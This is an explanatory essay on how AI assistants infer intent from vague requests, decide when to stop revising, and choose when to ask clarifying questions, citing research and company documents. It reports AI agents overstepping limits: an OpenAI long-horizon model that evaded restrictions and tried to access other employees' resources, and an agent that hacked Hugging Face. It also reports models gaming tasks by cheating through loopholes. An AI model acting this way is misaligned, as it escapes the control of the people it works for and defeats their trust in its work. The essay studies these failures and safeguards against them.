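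Another AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared the first, second and last versions of ten abstracts from a run with the randomness turned off. It chose the last version every time and detected no change in meaning.

This isn't a replication, because Wu and colleagues did not try a vague request. The difference could come from the newer model, or from an abstract containing nearly everything needed to edit it. The result does show that repeated revision doesn't have to bloat a text, at least when each request states the standard and the limits.

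### Vague requests can help at first

An assistant's first answer often has obvious room for improvement, so a vague request for something better can be worth making. In an informal trial in early 2025, a programmer asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a program that takes a million random numbers, picks out those whose digits add up to 30, and finds the difference between the largest and the smallest. The first program was correct and ran in 657 milliseconds. The programmer then typed "write better code" four times, keeping the whole conversation in context.

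The four rewrites ran 2.7, 5.1, 4.1 and about 100 times as fast as the first version, although the second rewrite needed repairs before it would run. The largest gain came in the fourth, after the slowdown in the third had suggested that the gains were over. The programmer had wanted only a faster method, but by then Claude had also added tools for logging performance, a formatted display of the results and other features suited to a large company's software.

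In a second attempt, the instructions defined "fully optimized" in advance, including a rule against unnecessary code. The model's first program was 59 times as fast as the original. But the next revisions added digits using a method that works for hexadecimal numbers and gives wrong sums for decimal ones. After the programmer pointed this out, the final version was correct and 95 times as fast as the original. The clearer standard saved several rounds and kept the code short, but the programmer still had to check the results. This is one exercise with one model, so it can't establish how often either approach works.

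On some tasks, even the first revision doesn't help. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) measured how much information about the right answer each revision added on a question-answering test. One round of reflection added almost nothing or did harm, and when the same model revised its own answer for up to five passes, the gains levelled off immediately. The model already had the question and its answer, and asking it to look again gave it no new facts.

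A user's complaint gives the model new information. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) started with answers that a model had already tried to improve without feedback, but that still had the fault the user had complained about. When the model tried again with the complaint, a judge preferred the new answers. The researchers chose cases in which they already knew that the feedback had worked once, so the result doesn't show how often feedback helps. But it fits the stationery maker's case, where the assistant can learn why she isn't satisfied from "it still slips off 20 sheets" but not from a second "make it better".

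*The highest quality codebase* (Gricha, 2025) describes telling a coding agent 200 times to improve the same program. Discussing the post on the forum Hacker News, a commenter reported a similar experience with Claude. It often found the cause of an error message faster than the commenter could, but it struggled to get beyond basic suggestions when asked whether anything could be improved. It warmly recommended a software library that had already been considered and rejected, and once it heard the reason, it could explain the problem well. This is only an anecdote, but here too the model lacked a fact that only the user's side knew.

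### When does it stop?

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* is a paper about loops in which one step checks an answer and another repairs it, and it gives a simple formula for what repeated revision does. Let Q be the chance that the present answer is right. Each revision has a chance α of fixing a wrong answer and a chance β of damaging a right one. If the model revises every time, *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) gives the chance after the next round as:

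Q(t+1) = Q(t) × (1 − β) + (1 − Q(t)) × α

Another revision makes an answer more likely to be right only if Q, its current chance of being right, is below α / (α + β), where α is the chance that a revision fixes a wrong answer and β is the chance that it spoils a right one. If α is 30% and β is 10%, the threshold is 75%. An answer with a 50% chance of being right improves to 60% after one revision and 66% after two. An answer that starts at 90% falls to 84% after one revision.

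With α and β constant, Q only moves towards the dividing line. Quality can rise and then fall only if one of them changes, most likely because the model fixes the easy faults first. If α dropped to 5% after three rounds, repeating the request in the same words would raise the same answer from 50% to about 70%, then lower it to 64% in the fourth round.

So much depends on whether a model can tell when to stop. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, tested this on a request with no outside standard. Six models each started with an empty system prompt and the task of creating "a better version of yourself", and decided for themselves what "better" meant. They could write a new prompt, test it in conversations, and then either adopt it or declare that they had finished. The usual limit was 20 versions, and each model had three runs.

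Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished every run within two versions. Of the other 12 runs, only one ended because the model declared itself finished. Stroganov let a run with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, continue to 101 versions, and it still didn't stop.

The models that kept revising made additions and changes that were easy to make. Grok-4 extended a list of values. At one point it added "health literacy" and called the result "a genuine step forward". GPT-5.1's prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400. GPT-4o kept its prompt about the same length but repeatedly replaced the wording, changing "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering".

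To test whether the changes helped, Stroganov generated new answers to test questions the models had written themselves, using both the earlier and the later prompt. The same model, using the earlier prompt, then judged each pair of answers without knowing which was which. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed.

| Model | Runs in which it stopped | Later prompt better | Earlier prompt better | No reliable difference |
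| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 of 3 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Grok-4 | 0 of 3 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The sixth model, Gemini-3 Pro, never stopped either, but its provider had withdrawn it before this check. Most of the Claude models' wins came from the first prompt they wrote, and their few later changes were as likely to hurt as to help. The numbers are small and the models judged their own work, but GPT-4o's 20 ties out of 20 would be unlikely if its revisions made much difference.

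The wording of the task also mattered. In another set of runs, Stroganov gave the models the same tools but told them they had no assigned goal. The four non-Claude models then declared themselves finished in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 1 of 12 when the task was to become better. A request for improvement seems to imply that there is always more to improve. The Claude models resisted this implication, apparently because they tested more and rejected most of their own drafts. Opus rejected about 72% of its drafts, while GPT-4o rejected less than 4%.

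Developers can't rely on every model to do this, so many set a fixed number of rounds. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) objects that a fixed limit ignores content. It wastes rounds on easy tasks, can cut hard ones short, and doesn't detect when the last three versions meant the same thing. The paper proposes stopping once the meaning has barely changed for several rounds in a row. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar rule based on edit distance.

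A rule based on wording would have caught Grok-4's tiny additions but missed GPT-4o, which replaced about 30% of the distinct words in its prompt each time while the answers stayed much the same. Comparing meanings might have caught both. Either rule can detect only that the text has stopped changing much, which can happen when a clip design holds just 15 sheets. The assistant needs the 20-sheet figure to know that the work is finished, and the figure could serve as an acceptance test if the stationery maker provided it.

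## Reading the aim and the unstated limits

Until the stationery maker gives that figure, the assistant has to infer her standard from a short sentence and its context. People do this for one another constantly. If she calls across the office, "Have you got a paper clip?", a colleague who has one brings it over, although she only asked whether he had one.

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in a conversation follow a cooperative principle, by which each says what their shared purpose calls for at that point. He divided the principle into maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and no more, say only what they have grounds to believe, stay relevant, and be clear. In one of his examples, a man standing by his car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. Her answer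 would be irrelevant if she thought the garage was shut, so he concludes that it's probably open, though she never said so.

The same reasoning partly helps an assistant with the paper clips. If the stationery maker had wanted gold plating, she would have mentioned it, because nobody could guess it. She left out what she thought was obvious, but it was obvious to her after a week of thinking about returned boxes, and the assistant lacks that background.

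A listener can also understand a request perfectly and still follow only its literal wording. A child who hears "put the tablet down" may lay it on the table and go on watching. In *Loopholes* (2025), Bridgers, Qian and colleagues ran three studies of this use of loopholes and found that it is widespread and that people mostly do it to their equals and superiors. Participants reliably told loopholes apart from compliance and refusal. They also predicted that people would be most likely to use a loophole when their goals conflicted with the speaker's and refusing openly would have bad consequences for them.

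Exploiting a loophole requires knowing what the speaker meant, since otherwise it would be a mistake. So an assistant that follows only the wording of a request may still have understood what the user meant.

### The instruction as evidence

A cooperative listener treats the words as a clue to what the speaker wants, and probability theory gives a way to calculate how strong the clue is. Suppose the assistant considers only two aims, fewer returns and higher output, and gives each a probability of 0.5 before it reads the request. Suppose also that an owner who wants fewer returns would type something like "make more or better paper clips" with probability 0.6, and one who wants higher output with probability 0.3, because she would usually have left out "better". Bayes' rule then gives:

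P(fewer returns | words) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 / 0.45 = 2/3

The words are twice as likely under the first aim, so its odds go from 1:1 to 2:1. If she then says that boxes are coming back, and that remark is nine times as likely from someone who wants fewer returns, the odds rise to 18:1, a probability of about 95%.

The starting probabilities matter as much as the words. On the website of a firm that sells bending machines, perhaps 80% of customers want higher output. Given the same sentence, the probability that a customer wants fewer returns would then be only one third.

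All these figures are invented, but the likelihoods can come from a theory of how people choose their words. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, tested one such theory with simple shapes. Suppose a speaker must identify a blue square, a blue circle or a green square with a single word, and she says "blue". The word fits both blue objects, but if she meant the circle she could have said "circle", which fits only one object. If speakers favour words in proportion to how far they narrow the choice, the probability of her saying "blue" is 1/2 when she means the blue square and 1/3 when she means the circle. A listener who thought both equally likely beforehand should therefore give the blue square a probability of 60%. People's guesses in the experiment closely followed the theory's predictions.

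Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) applied this kind of reasoning to robots in *Inverse Reward Design*. A robot normally takes the reward formula that its designer wrote as the definition of its task. They proposed that it should take the formula as evidence about the true goal, bearing in mind the surroundings for which the designer wrote it. They assumed that designers tend to pick formulas that work well in those surroundings:

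P(proxy | true goal) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true value of what a robot would do in those surroundings if it followed the proxy, and β is larger for designers who choose more carefully. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true goal, given the proxy.

In one example, a designer expects her robot to travel over dirt paths and grass, and she writes a formula that favours the paths. Later the robot comes to some lava. She hadn't planned for lava, so she would have written the same formula whether she thought lava was harmless or disastrous, and the formula is no evidence of which she thinks. A robot that remains uncertain and plans for the worse possibility will go around the lava. In simulations, robots that reasoned this way entered the lava much less often than robots that took the formula literally.

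The stationery maker didn't think about torn paper when she wrote her request, because her present clips seldom tear anything. She would have typed the same request whether or not she minded tearing, so the assistant can't conclude from her silence that she doesn't care. It has to rely on what it knows about people who buy paper clips. Her silence would be stronger evidence if she had thought about the matter. If the assistant tells her that thicker wire tears more paper and she answers "fine, use the thicker wire", she has probably accepted the tearing.

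A robot that plans for the worst by avoiding everything its designer failed to mention will also avoid a good footbridge. A milder approach is to look for a plan that does reasonably well under each likely aim. Suppose a second shift is worth 10 to the stationery maker if she wants output and −10 if she wants fewer returns. Under the same two aims, slower bending is worth −6 and 10, and a ridged wire that runs at the present speed is worth 0 and 8. If the probability is one third that she wants output and two thirds that she wants fewer returns, the three plans have expected values of about −3.3, 4.7 and 5.3. The ridged wire has the highest expected value, although it is not the best plan under either aim.

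### Several senses of "what the user wants"

These calculations assume that the user wants one thing and that the assistant only has to find it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several things an AI system could follow, which can lead to different actions. Four apply to the stationery maker. Suppose that she bought the cheapest wire in her last three orders, and that her firm loses money on paper clips however well they grip.

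| What the assistant follows | What it looks at | What it would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | The sentence she typed | Plan for more clips, or for clips that are better in some way |
| Expressed intentions | The sentence and its context | Design a clip that holds 20 sheets |
| Revealed preferences | Her past choices | Find the cheapest wire |
| Interests | What is good for her | Advise her to stop making clips |

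All four have problems. Following instructions brings back the problem of literal readings. Following intentions works better, but people can intend things that are foolish or harmful to others. Revealed preferences cover only choices a person has actually faced, and relying on them can repeat her past mistakes, which in this case may include her choice of the wire that caused the returns. Acting on her interests requires a view of what is good for her, which she may not share. Gabriel also considers what a person would want if she were informed and rational, and what the system morally ought to do. He favours principles that people with different moral views could all accept as fair.

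CeSIA's *Misalignment Risks*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, makes a similar division using the example of a request to fetch coffee. An assistant could fetch coffee, make it the way the person likes it, suggest tea if coffee would be bad for her, or act in her best interests whatever she asked for. According to CeSIA, researchers most often use "alignment" to mean that the system should do what the person intends.

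Intention is a sensible default for an assistant because it leaves the decision with the person who has to live with the result. The other senses are still useful. Her orders for cheap wire are evidence that she cares about cost, and her interests are a reason to tell her that the clips lose money, so she can decide whether to keep making them.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave, and both have settled on something close to this default. OpenAI introduced the 29 October 2026 edition of its document, the Model Spec, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, where it wrote that models need to go beyond the specific instructions they receive while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

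In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI on two opposite errors in interpreting instructions. OpenAI writes that a model which follows instructions only literally "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed", in cases the user did not foresee. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. In OpenAI's example of an angry email, the model may point out that the user could regret sending it, but the choice remains the user's.

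*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training Claude, similarly asks the model to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to "underlying goals and unstated standards".

The companies differ more in how they justify such guidance. Anthropic prefers to explain its reasons to the model, because a model that follows rules too rigidly can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. It keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes matters. OpenAI relies on a chain of command: the company sets the outer limits, developers direct their own products within those limits, and users direct the work within both. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. The two approaches should lead to much the same reply to a request about paper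 clips. The replies are more likely to differ when an instruction is lawful but unwise.

Both errors are easier to repair if the user can see what the assistant has assumed. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the October edition in which a user wants help comparing job offers. The model may use a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it tells her so and lets her correct it. In another example, which thezvi quotes, a user asks for chicken pad thai from somewhere nearby, and the model can see from an old order that she told a different restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to mention the allergy and check with her before it orders. It would be wrong to order without mentioning the allergy to her, or to add an allergy note without asking, since the note would give her medical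 information to another business.

thezvi thinks the pad thai case is a strange choice, because the dish normally comes with peanuts and someone with a severe allergy would hardly order it. His broader complaint is that many of the new examples have answers that are right for several reasons at once, so a model learns little from them about hard cases. The complaint seems fair for open-ended requests. It is easy to agree that an assistant should respect a peanut allergy, and much harder to say how far it may go in redesigning a product when someone asks for a better one.

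These documents also describe the companies' aims, and the models may behave differently. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the new edition. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec, but the tests cover written replies and not agents.

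### Understanding an aim and acting on it

In the popular version of the paper-clip story, a machine takes "get as many as you can" literally, a mistake today's assistants seldom make. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should change how people think about the risk. Earlier writers had expected it to be very hard to create a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could already do this fairly well when someone described an outcome and asked about it.

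He argued that people now have a usable judge of outcomes, before anyone has built a superintelligence. He was not accusing the earlier writers of thinking that a superintelligence would misunderstand English. He has since stressed that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, so the old picture of a machine that rigidly pursues a flawed goal doesn't describe them well.

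A machine that could outwit all of humanity, like the one in the paper clip story, would have to be extremely good at working out what people mean, so it would be odd if it misunderstood only the request for paper clips.

Rob Bensinger answered that argument in *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013), ten years before Barnett wrote. He agreed that a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant, but argued that it would act on the goals it ended up with when they built it, and that learning they had intended something else would give it no reason to change those goals. A salesman can understand that a customer wants the cheapest phone and still sell her the most expensive one. CeSIA likewise warns that even a perfect statement of what people want would not guarantee that a system pursues it.

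Barnett and Bensinger partly address different problems. Barnett's original argument is about how hard it is to state what people want, while Bensinger's is about how to get a machine to act on it. They disagree about how much danger remains once stating what people want becomes easier. That depends on whether training a model to understand what people mean also makes it act accordingly. Developers do train assistants to give replies that people approve of, which favours Barnett. Bensinger's side can answer that this training rewards whatever wins approval or passes the test, and exploiting a loophole sometimes does both.

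There is evidence for each side. The models that Yang and colleagues tested met many unstated requirements, which they could hardly have done by reading their instructions literally. But the models that METR caught cheating in 2025 could report that users wanted something else, so their behaviour closely resembles the loopholes that Bridgers and colleagues studied.

Cheating rates in *Every Model Cheats* differed widely between models, so the gap between understanding an aim and acting on it seems to depend on how developers train a model, and they can probably narrow it. Barnett is right that literal misreading is no longer the main worry with assistants. But METR's finding means his argument doesn't refute Bensinger's, and neither body of evidence comes from a system that could prevent people from correcting it.

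### What the request authorises

An assistant can understand the user's aim and still do something the user never allowed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced by a newer edition, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. OpenAI lists this as a misunderstanding of the task, but the aim, a tidy screen, was clear enough. The assistant misjudged the scope of the request, meaning the set of actions and changes it authorises.

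Few people list what they authorise, and an assistant that needed explicit permission for every step would be useless. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) addresses the same problem for human agents. It allows an agent to do what the principal's words or conduct state or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to her objectives. The test is how the agent reasonably understands her wishes when he acts. If the stationery maker says "sort out the returns", that would cover reading the complaints and drafting a letter to customers, but probably not promising them all a refund.

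The October edition of the Model Spec rejects deciding such cases by probability alone, which would have the assistant send the letter if it were 95% sure that she would approve. In the passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI tells the model that predicting the user's choice is no substitute for the choice itself. One reason to agree is that the assistant's estimate may be wrong in just the cases where it matters. Another is that she can't run her firm if letters go out whenever a program predicts that she would say yes. The assistant can also give her nearly all the benefit of sending the letter by leaving it as an unsent draft.

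Agents that work for a long time without supervision are harder to keep within these limits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods, which a limited number of OpenAI staff had been using. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The task came from a public contest whose rules ask entrants to submit their results to a public website, and the model followed the contest's rules, even though OpenAI had set restrictions to block outside access.

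The model failed partly because of how it weighed two conflicting directions in its context, one from the people it was working for and one from a contest page. A new employee would know that when her manager says "only", that instruction takes priority.

OpenAI also concluded that it could no longer rely on checking actions one at a time, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. An agent working on the clip returns might look up customers' addresses, write a letter and open the mail program. The stationery maker might allow any one of these steps and still be horrified by the result.

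OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that follows each task from start to finish and can stop it. It also trained the model to remember instructions better, because its models had been worse at this on long runs. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model had tried without good reason to access other employees' computing resources. By 20 July 2026, when it published this account, OpenAI had restored limited access and reported no serious cases since. This is the company's own assessment, and it acknowledged that a replay doesn't reproduce the original situation exactly.

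According to CNA, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Then, in September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The October 2026 Model Spec addresses some of this. Infobae reports that it gives clearer guidance on authorisation and on telling users about side effects. thezvi adds that the model should not get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or taking it indirectly. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or test, unless explicitly told otherwise.

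The same edition moved the general principle on controlling side effects from a level that nobody can override to one that users can override. The change makes sense where the effects fall on the user herself, though thezvi regrets it. If the stationery maker is happy for an agent to rearrange all her files, she should be able to allow it. Her permission counts for less when the effects fall on other people, such as customers who never agreed to receive anything.

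OpenAI has since released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies the company's announcements, lists it as available to developers from 17 November 2026. The notes mention better results on demanding tasks and shorter outputs, but not whether the new model stays within its authorised scope more reliably than GPT-6.1 Astra did.

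## When an assistant should ask before acting

When the assistant can't tell from the stationery maker's sentence what she wants, it can ask her. If it asked "What's wrong with the present clips?", she would mention the slipping stacks. But she has to stop and answer, and answering questions about everything she left out could be as much work as designing the clip herself. The assistant therefore needs a way to decide which questions are worth her time.

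### A game with one hidden goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a person and a robot as two players in what researchers now usually call an assistance game. At each step both players act, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ describes what the person wants. She knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability for each value that θ might have, and it learns more by watching her. The best pair of strategies is the one that maximises

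E[ Σ γ^t × R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) ]

which is the expected total reward over all steps t. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The robot's objective is always to get the person what she wants, without adopting her wants as its own. If it sees her make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee, without wanting any itself.

The players share a reward, and learning θ helps the robot earn more of it, so the robot has a reason to ask questions even without an added rule that it should. The person has a reason to teach, even if teaching slows her down. If she makes coffee as fast as she can, the robot may not learn where she keeps the spare beans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that there is always a best pair of strategies that depends only on the present state and the robot's current beliefs about θ.

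In one example, a person makes two items, which can be paper clips, staples or one of each. A robot watches her and then makes 90 paper clips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paper clip is worth θ to her and each staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.52, so she likes clips slightly more, and the robot at first considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she thought only about her own two items, she would make two clips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot would conclude that she probably has a clear preference for clips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the robot can tell that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

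This works only if the robot knows how she chooses. If it thought she picked her two items at random, it would learn nothing from them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a later analysis of such games, states that what the robot should believe after one action depends on how the person would act under each possible goal.

For years researchers could solve assistance games only for toy problems with around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of Minecraft, a task with more than 10^400 possible goals. With the assistant's help, a simulated builder needed 158 actions instead of 200, and the pair completed 80% of the house instead of 71%. The assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions real players needed.

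Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual training of chat assistants discourages them from asking questions or admitting doubt about what the user wants, because it rewards single replies that people rate highly.

### The ask-or-proceed rule

For a single question, the theory reduces to a short rule. Let p be the chance that the assistant has misread the request, L the cost of the wrong work that would follow, and c the cost of the question. If the answer would settle the matter, the assistant should ask when

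p × L > c

Suppose the assistant believes the stationery maker wants fewer returns, but there is a one-third chance that she wants higher output. A plan for the wrong aim would waste 12 minutes, so the expected loss from going ahead is 4 minutes. A question takes her 1 minute, so the assistant should ask. If she then mentions the returned boxes and the chance of a misreading drops to 5%, the expected loss falls to 0.6 minutes, and the assistant should proceed. In this example, asking and proceeding break even when the chance of a misreading is one in twelve, or about 8%.

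The cost of the wrong work matters as much as the chance of it. If the assistant is drafting a letter to all her customers and a wrong letter would take her five hours to put right, even a 5% chance of error costs 15 minutes on average. (Where an action needs her permission, the assistant has to ask whatever the sum comes to.)

The rule is a special case of a more general measure. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) define the value of asking a question a, after a conversation h, as

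V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E(U | h, a, o) ] − max_y E(U | h)

where o is the user's answer, y is what the assistant produces and U is its value to the user. The first term is the value of the best result the assistant could produce after hearing the answer, averaged over the answers she might give. The second is the value of the best it could produce now.

Of the three plans in the previous section, the ridged wire is the best one to propose without asking, with an expected value of 5.3. If the assistant knew her aim, it could propose a plan worth 10 whichever aim she has, so asking about her aim is worth about 4.7, before subtracting the drawbacks of asking. A question about the colour of the box is worth nothing if no answer would change the plan, however unsure the assistant is about the colour.

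A user's purpose can change which question is best to ask. Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the assistant should probably ask about the table.

### Ask, assume or carry on

An assistant that receives an incomplete request can ask about the gap, state an assumption and proceed, or answer as if nothing were missing. For the stationery maker, it could ask whether she wants more clips or fewer complaints, write "I'm assuming the problem is grip" at the top of a plan, or send her a plan for a second shift.

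Stating an assumption and carrying on suits work that the user can check quickly and undo. She only has to read a sentence, and otherwise she would have to discover the assumption herself.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measures how often deep-research agents respond in each way. These agents search the web over many steps and then write a long report with citations, so a wrong guess can waste a lot of work. The user may not find out until she has read the whole report.

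To learn what people leave out, the researchers asked three junior researchers to use one of these agents for two weeks. When an answer didn't meet their expectations, the three rewrote the query and tried again. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query included information missing from the first. The first query lacked the scope, such as a period or a population, in 45% of these 176 cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

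Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from complete questions in three existing test sets. They gave both versions to three agents, and another model scored each answer against the requirements of the complete question. The table shows how the agents responded to questions with all of this information removed. Each range covers the three test sets.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
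| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

Scores for these queries fell by between 26% and 65%. The citations supported the agents' claims about as well as before, so a reader could receive a well-sourced report on a somewhat different question. One query asked about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood to clot, as a treatment for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the query didn't mention the operation, DR Tulu wrote largely about people coughing up blood, and its score halved. In another case, the score rose when the query used vaguer terms.

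In three of the four conditions, answers lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it noticed no gap. The agents may have noticed gaps mainly where they were large, so this doesn't show that stating assumptions is harmful. No user was there to correct the stated assumptions, so the comparison also leaves out their main benefit.

The low rates of asking may also partly reflect the setting. The agents' instructions didn't mention that a query might be incomplete, and the public version of DR Tulu did not support follow-up messages. But in *MTRAG-UN*, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) told 13 models in the prompt to say when a question needed more information from the user. The models still did badly on such questions, because they tended to choose one plausible reading and answer it.

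### Knowing what is missing

How well the ask-or-proceed rule works depends on how accurately the assistant estimates what it doesn't know. Huang and colleagues, whose count k of missing facts appeared earlier, tested this with 5,251 problems from mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. Most problems came in several versions with the same starting information but different answers, so a model couldn't succeed by guessing the most likely answer.

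The researchers gave models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, three tasks: say how many facts were missing, choose which facts to request, and ask for facts one at a time until they were ready to answer. In the logic problems, the models mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one in only 0.6% of cases. But they tended to underestimate how many facts were missing. When two were missing, they guessed too few more than four times as often as too many.

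The models were worse at choosing the facts. No model picked exactly the right set in more than 40% of the logic problems with two missing facts, or in more than 20% of those with three. Telling them how many facts to choose helped only a little.

These models nearly always noticed a gap, while the research agents seldom did. This is probably because Huang and colleagues asked their models outright how much was missing, whereas Wen and colleagues waited to see whether the agents would raise it. An assistant may be able to recognise a gap when asked and still not look for one while it works.

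When a model's first question was irrelevant but its second was useful, it went on to collect enough information nearly as often as when it started well. The difference was within five percentage points for 12 of 14 models. The more facts were missing, the more success depended on whether the model kept asking, and many models stopped too soon.

The order of the questions also mattered in the medical problems. The choice of the next examination depends on whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic, and models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate even when they eventually had every fact. The stationery maker's assistant should likewise ask about the complaint before the budget.

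These tests treated every question as equally burdensome to answer. But she can give her budget in a few seconds, while finding out how often the clips slip on glossy paper might take an afternoon.

### Teaching a model to ask

Training can considerably improve the questions a model asks. Pranav M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a language model turn the rest into a short request. Their assistant, the small open model Qwen3-8B, could then question a simulated user, which was another language model that had the full description and instructions to answer only what the assistant asked. Finally, the assistant wrote its own description and earned a reward based on the share of hidden details it included.

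When the assistant could ask one question for each hidden detail, the untrained version recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained version recovered 78.2%. When they couldn't ask questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%. Training therefore improved the assistant's questions but barely changed its guesses.

The trained versions still had trouble deciding when to stop asking questions. When they could choose how many to ask, they generally asked fewer and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. Huang and colleagues found the same early stopping in a very different kind of task.

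### Using the answer

Asking a good question doesn't help if the assistant then mishandles the reply. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026) separates the decision to ask from the answer that follows, using conversations about company accounts. In one, a user asks for the percentage change in net sales "in that period", and the right response is to ask which product she means. She replies "Frozen Kefir". The assistant then has to recall from an earlier question that the period is 2018 to 2019, find the two figures in a table and calculate a rise of 12.76%.

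Su and Healey trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on conversations like this. Before training, Llama asked in only 0.3% of the cases where it should have, and Qwen in 5%. Afterwards they asked in 68% and 71%. But when they did ask, they reached the right answer only 28% and 18% of the time.

The paper concludes that the main bottleneck is answering after the clarification, but its results only partly support this. The trained models also got only 38% and 36% of the unambiguous questions right when they answered directly, so much of their difficulty was in reading accounts and doing the calculation. The bottleneck could explain the remaining gap of about 10 points for Llama and 18 for Qwen. But that gap also includes cases in which the model asked the wrong question and the simulated user replied only "irrelevant".

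Models seem to fail at different stages in different tasks. In the logic problems of Huang and colleagues, models answered correctly once the researchers supplied all the missing facts, so their failures came from poor questions. In games of Twenty Questions, the researchers gave several models the same completed set of questions and answers, and the stronger models identified the target more often, so using the answers was a separate difficulty there.

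Asking is less useful if the assistant may still make the mistake after getting a reply. In the 12-minute example, a question saves the stationery maker 4 minutes on average if it always prevents the mistake. If it prevents the mistake only one time in four, it saves her 1 minute, which is as long as she takes to answer. An assistant that is poor at using replies should therefore ask less often, though using them better would help her more.

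### Annoyance, missing answers and drafts

Questions annoy people, and an assistant that asks too many may lose its users. The rule accounts for this if c includes irritation and interruption as well as time. c may then be higher for a fifth question than for the first. An agent that asks a question at midnight may not get an answer until morning, so it does better to continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

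Better questions can also reduce the burden. Pranav M R and colleagues tested their assistant with 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Half the rounds used the trained model and half used the untrained one.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
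| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in the exchange | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

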